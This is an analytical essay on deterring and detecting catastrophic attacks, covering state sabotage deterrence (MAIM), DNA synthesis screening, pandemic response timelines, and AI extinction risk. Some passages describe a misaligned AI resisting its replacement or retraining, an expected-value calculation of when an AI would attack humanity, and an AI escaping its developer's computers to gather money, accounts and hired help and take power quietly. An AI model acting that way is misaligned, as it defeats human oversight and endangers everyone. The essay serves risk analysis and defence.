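Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence for states that compete to build superintelligence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. If a state came close to building an AI that could let it dominate its rivals, or that it might fail to control, the rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting the AI's training. If that failed, they could hack the data center's power or cooling systems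 or, in an extreme case, bomb the data center.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already exists because large AI projects are so hard to protect. Building a data center deep underground could take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore works largely by denial: a government that expects sabotage has less to gain from a race for dominance, because its project will probably fail and waste the money. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services and leave the services alone, so that a government that holds back can keep them.

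This could deter a government that has a large data center and believes its rivals are watching. It is much less useful against a terrorist who runs a stolen model on a few computers. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM works only if destabilizing AI capabilities stay in the hands of rational actors. Because they consider rogue actors less predictable, they would limit what rogues can do instead of trying to influence their intentions. Governments would track advanced AI chips and prevent smuggling, while developers would guard their models against theft and build in safeguards against misuse. This plan relies on denying rogues the ability to cause a catastrophe, so it challenges premise 4 more than premise 5.

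*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers what would happen if that effort failed and advanced AI spread to terrorists. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI, point out that suicide terrorists have little to lose from retaliation. They conclude that the kind of deterrence that restrained the nuclear powers would not apply, and that defenders would have to be able to block every offensive technology. They doubt this is possible, because some weapons may be much easier to make than to defend against.

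Their argument is convincing for retaliation against the attackers themselves. It does not rule out deterring a suicide attacker's suppliers, or persuading an attacker that a particular weapon will not work. If AI let one person act without suppliers or colleagues, only persuasion would remain, and it would fail against someone willing to try however unlikely success was.

Barnett and Scher also doubt that deterrence by threat of sabotage would remain stable between states. Governments would have to discover a forbidden project and stop it before it produced a dangerous AI. A project that needs many thousands of chips is easier to find and stop in time than one that can make an existing model dangerous with a little extra training. AI projects would need security that terrorists could not breach but rival governments could. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side learned to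 protect itself.

Even a stable standoff would not remove the risk of misaligned AI. Barnett and Scher note that governments that don't want to dominate each other might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful, because a state would have its own reason to sabotage a rival's project if it feared the rival would lose control of the AI. In either case, the threat is aimed at the people building the AI and would not deter an AI that had already escaped from them.

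### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider how people might deter the AI itself. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it at will. The company has reason to replace an AI whose goals only partly match its own. A misaligned AI that can reason about its situation would expect this and try to prevent it. Like the third actor in the table, it would expect to lose everything by waiting, so the threat of further legal penalties would do little to deter it.

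Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. For example, people might offer an AI computing power to pursue its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Each side would benefit, and an AI that attacked would give up all its future trade.

The value of future trade to an AI depends on how long the AI expects it to last. Suppose trade yields 1 unit of value per period, and the AI values each period 90 percent as much as the one before. Trade that continues forever is worth 10. If defeating humanity is worth 15 and failure is worth nothing, the AI should attack only if its chance of success is above 67 percent. If it expects its developers to replace it after two periods, trade is worth 1.9, and a 13 percent chance of success is enough.

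A promise not to shut the AI down would be less reliable than trade. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could not credibly promise to respect a right against shutdown as AI became more capable. The right would also help the AI only at people's expense, so they would be tempted to withdraw it, whereas trade gives them their own reason to keep trading. A contract not to destroy each other would not work either, because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach.

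Trager and Zagorcheva's work on terrorism suggests how to design such an offer. They argue that a concession helps deterrence only if the state can later take it back, so releasing captured militants gives a government little leverage over their group. A one-time gift to an AI would have the same weakness, but people could cut off a regular supply of computing power.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, within a wide margin of human level. People can switch off a weaker AI, while a much stronger one might need nothing from them and have nothing to fear. Bengio similarly argues that deals work only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. In the trading example, an AI with a 95 percent chance of victory would attack even if it expected trade to last forever.

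The proposal is also better suited to conflict between humans and AIs in general than to a single rogue. Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as one player, which may be reasonable if the AIs are copies with the same goals. If their goals differ, most might prefer trade while one wants something people would never agree to, such as human extinction. Property rights could help that AI pay for an attack. But a catastrophe would end the other AIs' trade with people, so they would have their own reason to join the defenders.

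## Signs of preparation and how well they can be detected

Defenders who cannot deter attackers may still be able to find them. Premise 6 is that nobody catches the attackers while they are preparing. To catch them, defenders need a precursor, which is an observable sign that someone is preparing an attack, such as a purchase, a building, a payment or a remark to a friend.

### What makes a precursor useful

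A useful precursor has three properties:

- It is hard to avoid, so most attackers produce it.
- It is rare in innocent activity, so few harmless people produce it.
- It appears early enough for defenders to investigate and intervene.

Some threats have much better precursors than others:

| Threat | Hard to avoid? | Rare in innocent activity? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Yes, every bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Yes, few places make or store them | Usually, since production takes years |
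| Biological weapon | Partly, since an attacker needs biological material and somewhere to work | Mostly not, since hospitals and universities use the same things | Possibly, if someone recognizes the signs |
| Cyberattack | Barely, since a computer and skill may be enough | No | Often only once the intrusion begins |
| AI acting alone | Partly, since it needs computing power and perhaps money, accounts and hired people | No, ordinary businesses use all of these | Unknown |

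A nuclear program is the easiest kind of preparation to notice because it needs scarce material and large plants. Bostrom notes that no non-state group is known to have ever had a nuclear weapon. States have hidden plants for a time, but other governments have usually found out before the program was finished. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before it had begun enriching uranium, so other governments had years to respond.

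Defenders can misread a sign that also has an innocent explanation. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were for ordinary rockets.

A biological weapons program can fit into a few rooms, and nearly everything in them also has a peaceful use. Civilian cover can conceal a very large program too. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons, many of them in an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Western governments understood the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

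Someone preparing a cyberattack can write and test the software at home, leaving almost no physical trace. Defenders usually get their first chance to detect the preparations when the attacker starts probing a network.

An AI acting alone is easiest to watch while it runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can record what it does. If it copied itself elsewhere, it would need computing power, and it might open accounts, move money or hire people for physical tasks. Cloud companies and banks see honest customers do these things every day, so they may not notice anything unusual. Barnett and Scher think rival governments can probably detect the many thousands of chips used to train a leading model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so this sign is much weaker once the model has been trained. The people an AI hires may give better warning, since they can become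 suspicious and call the police.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario is alarming partly because the weapon can be made from glass, metal and a battery, which nearly everyone owns. Owning these materials therefore wouldn't help identify an attacker. Banning glass would make it rare among innocent people, so having it would become a useful warning sign, but the ban would severely disrupt ordinary life.

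### The base-rate problem

Even a sign that is rare among innocent people can produce mostly false alarms if plotters are much rarer still. Suppose ten people in a country of 100 million are plotting a catastrophe. A test catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent people. On average, it produces

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms

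Only about one flagged person in 10,000 is a plotter, even though the test wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. This is called the base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of plotters in the population.

The same result follows from Bayes' theorem, which is a rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of plotters flagged ÷ share of innocent people flagged)

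The odds that a random person is a plotter are about 1 to 10 million. The test multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990, which leaves odds of about 1 to 10,000. To reach even odds, defenders would need evidence about ten million times as common among plotters as among everyone else.

Making the test catch every plotter would raise the expected number of plotters caught by only 0.1. Reducing the false alarm rate would be far more useful. Cutting it from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent would reduce the number of false alarms from 100,000 to 10,000.

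Defenders can achieve a much larger reduction by combining signs. If they investigate only people flagged by two independent tests of this quality, they can expect 9.8 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A police force could manage that caseload, in which about one suspect in 11 would be a plotter. A third such test would leave 9.7 true alarms and, on average, 0.1 false ones.

Real signs are rarely this accurate. Suppose each of three independent signs appears in half of all plotters and 1 percent of innocent people. Flagging only people who show all three again produces about 100 false alarms, but it misses about nine of the ten plotters. Flagging anyone who shows at least one would catch most of the plotters, along with about three million innocent people.

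Several signs may also share an innocent cause. A vaccine researcher might buy laboratory equipment, read about dangerous pathogens and order biological material, all for the same research. If a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the first test are also flagged by the second, 10,000 false alarms remain instead of 100. Defenders therefore gain most from combining different kinds of signs. A suspicious order and a threat to a relative are less likely to have the same innocent explanation than two suspicious orders.

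Defenders can also reduce false alarms by testing fewer people. Suppose 100,000 people have the skills and access that an attack requires, and all ten plotters are among them. The original test then produces 9.9 true alarms and 100 false ones, which is as good a result as applying two tests to the whole country. But if only five of the plotters belong to this group, defenders miss the other five.

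The number of investigators also limits how quickly alarms can be checked. If each alarm takes one investigator a week, 100,000 alarms would keep 2,000 investigators busy for about a year. A rich country could afford that, but a plot might succeed before anyone investigated the right person. Finishing in a month would take about 25,000 investigators, or 25 if there were only 100 false alarms.

### What people knew about Aum Shinrikyo

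Police and neighbors had many signs that something was wrong at Aum Shinrikyo before it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. In November 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented families opposed to the sect, vanished from his home with his wife and baby son. Relatives found an Aum badge in the home. One of the killers later left the sect and sent the police a map of where the child was buried, but a search found nothing. Investigators recovered the three bodies only after the subway attack.

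In the summer of 1993, people living near an Aum building in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained about a foul smell. The sect was spraying anthrax from the roof. Officials collected some of the fluid, but nobody identified the bacteria until years later.

Signs of the chemical program were much stronger. In June 1994 a sarin attack in Matsumoto eventually killed eight people. Its targets included judges who were hearing a land case against Aum. The police concentrated on an innocent local man who had reported the attack and kept chemicals at home. In July villagers near Aum's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of fumes. The police took soil samples nearby, and by November a laboratory had found residue from sarin production in them. A newspaper published the finding on January 1, 1995, and Aum hurriedly destroyed much of its stock and disguised the factory.

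Several things kept the authorities from acting on these signs sooner. Aum had been a legally recognized religious organization since 1989, and officials were wary of appearing to persecute a religion, as the prewar Japanese state had done. Police in three prefectures were separately investigating the kidnapping, the Matsumoto attack and the soil samples. Making sarin was not itself a crime until the Japanese parliament banned it in April 1995. A sect spraying nerve gas was also so unusual that investigators had little reason to consider it until they had put several clues together.

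In March 1995, Aum learned that the police were preparing to raid the sect and attacked the Tokyo subway two days before the raid, hoping to disrupt it. Even after the police detect a plot, attackers who have a weapon ready and learn that the police are coming can still strike first.

Aum's case is good evidence that a large group has trouble hiding a weapons program for years, but weaker evidence that a biological program would be detected. The sect's chemical factory produced fumes, a residue and victims, while its biological attacks of 1990 attracted no attention. Its later biological work in Kameido did produce a foul smell, but a competent group might have avoided that.

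### Attackers who tell others in advance

Many attackers reveal their intentions before they act, which researchers call leakage. In a 2014 article, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. In 64 percent of the cases, the person had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. In a 2002 study of 37 attacks at American schools, the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that in about four attacks in five, at least one other person had known the attacker was considering or planning it.

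Kevin Strom and colleagues examined American terrorist plots from 1999 to 2009 and found that more than 80 percent of the foiled ones were discovered through observations by the public or law enforcement.

These studies start with people who carried out or planned attacks, so they measure how often plotters talk, but not how many people say similar things and never plan anything. Because attackers are rare, most threats can come from harmless people even if many attackers make them. A friend who knows the speaker well may judge a threat better than a stranger who reads the same words in a database.

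It is also uncertain whether someone planning a pandemic would talk as freely as a gunman. One possible example of an attacker who did talk is Bruce Ivins, who the FBI concluded had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The year before, he had told a counselor that he planned to poison a young woman. He belonged to a small group of people whom the government was already supposed to be checking. Yet an expert panel that reviewed his records concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it.

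AI could make leakage less common by reducing a plotter's need for helpers, each of whom might inform on the plot. A commercial chatbot's developer might still notice a plotter's requests for help, but it would have no such chance if the plotter ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

### Screening orders for DNA

DNA synthesis screening is an attempt to make preparations for a biological attack easier to detect. Companies make DNA and RNA to order, and laboratories use them to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and much else. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Screening does not eliminate every biological threat, but it lets suppliers check orders for these sequences before filling them.

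Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes order screening from a supplier's point of view. The supplier first compares the order with known sequences from pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the product. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares several recent standards and finds they agree on this tiered approach, under which suppliers should verify every customer's identity and make further checks on those who order a sequence of concern.

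The two stages help with the base-rate problem. A flag alone is weak evidence because, as *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out, legitimate research often requires sequences from dangerous pathogens. But there are far fewer flagged orders than orders overall, and the customer's identity and purpose provide a different kind of evidence. A vaccine laboratory can easily explain why it needs such a sequence, and few customers with innocent purposes would give a false identity.

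For decades, screening was mostly voluntary. In 2006, journalists bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) cites the purchase as evidence of inadequate vetting. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. The consortium now has 36 members with about 80 percent of the global market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

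An attacker's chance of being screened may not be 80 percent, because attackers need not choose suppliers the way other customers do. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" in which one supplier's failure can undermine the work of all the others. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a supplier that skips it may win business from those that screen. Many suppliers want the government to regulate them because the defense is only as strong as its weakest supplier.

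The United States began to attach conditions to research funding in 2024, when the White House told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and the new policy appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main requirements:

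- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years.
- Suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve, and the screening services also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
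- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will also test suppliers and screening software instead of relying on companies' assurances. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and a later administration could revise it.

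Its largest gap is that it does not bind privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that they account for 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States. As of mid-November 2026, two bills that could close the gap, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending. The Senate bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers and scientists in calling for such a law (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)).

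Rules elsewhere are uneven. Britain has issued guidance, and the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with new biosecurity safeguards in December 2025, which was still in early negotiation in mid-2026 (Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*). An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country is obliged to adopt it, and some countries have no explicit rules. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

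Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, employs Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), whose *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* sets a target of more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. They are optimistic, but acknowledge that advances in biology and AI could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They therefore want to collect signs of misuse from other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories, and pass them to the police.

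A supplier that refuses a suspicious order keeps only its own product from the customer. If it also reports the order, other suppliers and the police can look for further signs from the same customer. Nobody did this well with the clues about Aum Shinrikyo.

### Where more defenders help

When defenders are a large majority, many more people are in a position to notice signs of a plot. If each of 20 people who come into contact with a plot independently has a 5 percent chance of recognizing it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With 40 people, it is 87 percent.

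Detection still depends heavily on luck. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory containing samples labeled as dangerous pathogens. Investigators did not show that anyone there was planning an attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that the United States still relies too much on such accidental discoveries. It notes that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

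Adding observers accomplishes little if nobody analyzes their reports. Suppose an observer has a 64 percent chance of noticing a plot and always reports it, but the authorities connect the report with other evidence for only 10 percent of reported plots. They catch 6.4 percent of plots. Adding a second, independent observer raises this to 8.7 percent, while making the connection for half of reported plots would raise it to 32 percent. The extra observer would also send more false alarms, which could make the analysis worse.

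A majority of defenders could use its money and AI systems to compare reports from many police forces and suppliers. AI could do this faster than people can, provided that the organizations share their reports and someone has the authority to act on them. Aum Shinrikyo's neighbors had supplied enough clues for a serious investigation, so one office that received all the clues would probably have helped more than additional neighbors would.

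Better analysis could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example with one attempt a year, if defenders stopped 90 percent of attempts during preparation instead of 50 percent, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would fall from 46 to 12 percent.

Premise 6 is least plausible for a nuclear program or a large organization like Aum, and most plausible for a skilled person who works alone, tells nobody and has an ordinary reason to own everything the attack requires. A thousand more observers might see that person every day without noticing anything unusual.

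## How fast harm becomes irreversible and how fast defenders react

If nobody notices a plot, defenders have to stop the attack after it begins. Premise 7 is that they cannot contain it in time. Time to irreversibility runs from the start of an attack until no available response can prevent the catastrophe. Reaction time is how long defenders need to notice the attack, decide what to do and act on a large enough scale. They can contain the attack only if their reaction time is shorter than the time to irreversibility.

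Having more defenders speeds up some parts of the response but may slow others. With more hospitals and laboratories, someone will probably notice a new disease sooner, and more factories can produce more vaccine. But 30 governments that have to agree on travel restrictions may take longer than one government acting alone, while a rogue can act without anyone's agreement.

### An outbreak that doubles every five days

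If an outbreak starts with N₀ infections and the total doubles every D days, it reaches N infections after

t = D × log₂(N ÷ N₀)

Suppose an attacker infects 100 people and the total doubles every five days. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, or 800,000 times the original 100. Reaching that number takes 19.6 doublings, or 98 days. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions:

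| Assumption | Days until 1 percent of the world is infected |
|---|---|
| 100 first infections, doubling every 5 days | 98 |
| Doubling every 2.5 days instead | 49 |
| 10,000 first infections instead of 100 | 65 |
| Countermeasures from day 30 stretch the doubling time to 10 days | 166 |
| The same countermeasures start on day 60 | 136 |

Infecting a hundred times as many people at the start saves the attacker 33 days, but halving the doubling time saves more. Defenders gain more time the earlier they start slowing the spread.

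If the disease killed half of the people it infected, it would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 percent of humanity, after infecting 30 percent. By the formula, infections would grow from 1 to 30 percent in only 25 more days. The outbreak would become irreversible before then, because countermeasures take time to work and some of the people already infected would die regardless.

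The formula leaves out changes in behavior. In early 2020 many people began staying home before their governments told them to, and people would probably be more careful with a deadlier disease. The formula also leaves out saturation, the slowing of an epidemic as it runs out of people to infect. Saturation has little effect when 1 percent of the world has been infected but a large one at 30 percent, so the last stage would take longer than the 25 days the formula gives.

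Even so, the faster rows of the table are plausible. Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, note that the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus infected a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its sequencing in South Africa, even though many of those people had already been vaccinated.

### The 100 Days Mission

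The most prominent attempt to shorten reaction time is the 100 Days Mission, which began in 2021. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) defines the mission's goal as having safe, effective and affordable tests, treatments and vaccines developed, approved and available for scale-up within 100 days after a pandemic threat is identified.

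The 100 days begin when someone identifies the threat and end before most people have been vaccinated. Suppose doctors recognize the disease in the five-day example on day 33, when 10,000 people have it. A vaccine that met the goal would be ready for mass production on day 133. Without countermeasures, the outbreak would have passed 1 percent of humanity five weeks earlier. The US National Biodefense Strategy sets a more demanding goal of making vaccines widely available to American residents within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen. Gopal and colleagues point out that even this would be too late to stop a virus that spreads as fast as Omicron.

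Covid-19 vaccines took much longer, although they were the fastest ever developed. Gopal and colleagues count 586 days until they had reached a billion people. The main stages took roughly:

- two months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to the first injection in a human trial
- eight months until Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine worked
- one month until American regulators authorized it
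- eight months until vaccines had reached a billion people

A faster response would still save many lives. Africanews' *Fairer vaccine sharing could save millions in next pandemic, study finds* (2026) describes a model of a global influenza pandemic in which faster vaccine development cut deaths from 58.5 million to 23.9 million. Distributing the vaccines by population instead of ability to pay saved another 2.7 million people, but deaths in rich countries rose from 2.4 to 3.9 million, so those countries might resist this distribution. The remaining 23.9 million deaths would be terrible, but far below Bostrom's threshold.

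Progress toward the 100-day goal has been uneven. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the goal is "not yet achievable in many areas". In 2025 a vaccine against the Nipah virus entered the first mid-stage trial for that disease, and vaccines against MERS and Lassa, two other dangerous viruses, also reached that stage. But the United States closed programs for new coronavirus vaccines and antiviral drugs, and several European countries cut their funding. Tests for new diseases routinely miss the 100-day mark. In a survey for the mission, more than 90 percent of respondents called access to patient samples a critical constraint on developing tests.

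The Bundibugyo virus, which scientists have known since 2007, caused an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026. By September 13 there had been more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, and there was still no licensed vaccine, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, was supporting five candidates by late August. The newest had not yet finished laboratory and animal testing (CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026)).

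According to Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, manufacturers had little reason to invest in a vaccine for a rare disease when they could not predict demand (The Standard, *Race Against Ebola*). This was a bigger obstacle than scientific ignorance. A rogue could choose a pathogen that companies had neglected for the same reason. In September, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged a combined $240 million toward CEPI's next five-year plan (CEPI, 2026), but most of the benefit would come in later outbreaks.

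### Outbreaks that everyone sees and outbreaks that nobody notices

Esvelt, who coauthored the paper by Gopal and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of catastrophic pandemic. A "Wildfire" pandemic is fast, visible and very deadly. A "Stealth" pandemic causes few or no symptoms at first, infects most of humanity and does severe harm years later. Gopal and colleagues compare the Stealth pathogen to a version of HIV that spreads as easily as a respiratory virus.

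A Wildfire pandemic would be obvious, but defenders would struggle to act quickly enough because the disease would spread before vaccines arrived. Gopal and colleagues worry most about the workers who supply food, water, power and law enforcement. If too many of them died, or stayed home for fear of infecting their families, other people would have to go out in search of supplies and would spread the disease further. This could happen even if the workers overestimated the danger. Gopal and colleagues therefore want these workers to have reliable protective equipment before an outbreak begins.

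The collapse they describe is hypothetical, and history gives only loose guidance on how likely it is. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century without ending organized society, but most people then lived close to where their food grew. Most essential workers kept working during the Covid-19 pandemic, but that disease was far less deadly than a Wildfire disease would be.

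A Stealth pandemic would evade the usual method of detecting outbreaks, which depends on sick people going to a doctor. Laboratories rarely sequence viruses from patients with mild colds. People would also have no reason to change their behavior, so the simple doubling formula would describe the early spread better than it would for a Wildfire disease. Even fast vaccine development could come too late, because it would start only after someone noticed the outbreak.

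Gopal and colleagues estimate that if someone did notice, researchers would have at least a year before the delayed illness began. They could use that time to look for a treatment, but there would be much less time to stop the spread. It would also be hard to persuade people to act, because elected leaders would have to impose burdensome restrictions when nobody was in the hospital, to prevent deaths that might occur after they had left office.

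### Early warning from sewage and travelers

Gopal and colleagues propose detecting a Stealth pandemic through metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular viruses. A network would sequence sewage from aircraft and travel hubs and look for fragments that are becoming exponentially more common. Any pathogen has to spread exponentially to cause a pandemic, so the method could detect even a previously unknown one.

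Earlier detection quickly becomes expensive. In the five-day example, a network that can detect the virus once one person in 100,000 is infected does so on day 48, while one that needs one in 1,000 does so on day 81. If the amount of sequencing has to rise in proportion to the rarity of the virus, gaining those 33 days takes a hundred times as much sequencing. This could still be worth the money, because about 80,000 people would be infected at the earlier detection and eight million at the later one.

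Existing programs are smaller than the proposed network. In 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began collecting samples from volunteers arriving at American airports, and it later added wastewater from aircraft. The program has mostly looked for new variants of Covid-19 and other known viruses. SecureBio, which Esvelt cofounded, has sequenced American wastewater without choosing the targets in advance. But a virus could spread for weeks in countries without such monitoring before a traveler brought it to a country with monitoring.

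An alarm would not show whether the new virus was dangerous, because harmless viruses also spread quickly. Gopal and colleagues suggest recruiting respected scientists and doctors beforehand who could assess a warning within days. They expect such experts to recognize most engineered pathogens immediately, but nobody has tested this on a real case.

### Minutes for missiles, perhaps years for an AI

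Other attacks leave defenders very different amounts of time:

| Threat | How long it takes | Hardest part for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | About 30 minutes between continents, less from a nearby submarine | Deciding, since leaders may have only a few minutes |
| Cyberattack | Minutes to spread in some cases, hours or days in others | Acting, since staff may have to repair thousands of machines |
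| Wildfire pandemic | Weeks or months | Acting, since vaccines take longer |
| Stealth pandemic | Months to spread, years to cause severe illness | Noticing, then persuading people to act |
| AI that gathers power quietly | Possibly years | Noticing, then agreeing when to intervene |

A fast attack can still leave defenders time to undo the harm. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, but administrators later removed it. In 2017 the NotPetya attack crippled the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. A cyberattack would be much harder to reverse if it destroyed power equipment that takes months to replace, because people depend on electricity for water, food and medical care. The defenders' deadline would then depend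 on how long people could manage without power, however quickly the software had spread.

An AI might take years to gather power quietly, for example by acquiring money and making businesses depend on it. Nobody has observed a successful takeover of this kind, so any estimate of how long one would take is speculative. Years would be plenty of time to respond if defenders could tell something was wrong. But each step might look harmless, and switching the AI off would become more disruptive as people came to rely on it, so defenders could miss their last chance to intervene without knowing it.

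### Death, collapse, extinction and loss of control

Whether defenders are in time also depends on what they are trying to prevent. "Irreversible catastrophe" can mean several things:

- Mass death: a large share of humanity dies, but the survivors can rebuild.
- Collapse: the systems that provide food, power and order stop working. People may restore them, though nobody knows how long that would take.
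- Extinction: no human beings are left.
- Permanent loss of control: people may survive, but they can never again decide their own future.

A pandemic could lead to famine. Gopal and colleagues warn that three billion people would starve if the workers who make and distribute industrial fertilizer stopped working. Defenders who had failed to stop the pandemic could still prevent many of those deaths by restoring production before food ran out.

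A 2025 study by RAND asked whether AI could cause extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They examined three methods:

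- Nuclear weapons: RAND concluded that even all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world would probably leave survivors. People are too widely dispersed, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- Pathogens: RAND considered this a plausible route to extinction. However, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To finish the job, the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
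- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate: ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, but a few hundred million metric tons of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not. The Sociable quotes the study as saying that this "does present a true extinction threat", though it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

The greenhouse-gas scenario would be hard to hide, because RAND's scenario needs more than 10,000 times the emissions that scientists have already managed to detect in a case involving a banned refrigerant gas. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was producing the gas again, after detecting about 13,000 extra metric tons of emissions a year. Those emissions had begun about five years earlier, so detection might not be quick.

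Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as a goal, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because it would have to continue its attack after society began to collapse.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, objected that RAND had considered only three methods and that a superintelligence might find others. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, also argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The reply argues that once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method, over any period.

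The example shows that an attacker can win by killing only a small part of a population. But the bombing came after four days of fighting, with German troops already deep inside the country, so the 1,150 deaths were only part of the harm that led to the surrender. The Dutch regained their freedom in 1945 because other countries were still fighting Germany. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside power would be left to fight it, so loss of control could be permanent even if almost everyone survived.

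RAND's findings weaken the single-rogue objection as it applies to extinction. A person who dies while releasing a pathogen cannot hunt for survivors in remote places, and an AI that was still running would have to keep overcoming people who now knew about it. The claim that a rogue needs to succeed only once therefore applies better to devastation than to extinction. It could also apply to permanent loss of control if one victory ended all resistance.

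### Which delays AI can shorten

AI can probably help defenders most with noticing an attack and designing a response. It can search sequencing data for unusual patterns and predict which parts of a virus a vaccine should target. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat cites VaxSeer, an MIT system whose choices of influenza strains for vaccines outperformed the World Health Organization's in nine of ten seasons. Influenza is a familiar virus with decades of data, so this result is weaker evidence of how well AI would work against a pathogen nobody has studied.

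Faster design would have saved little time on Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna chose its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. Even if AI had eliminated the two months before the first human trial, vaccines would still have taken more than 500 days to reach a billion people.

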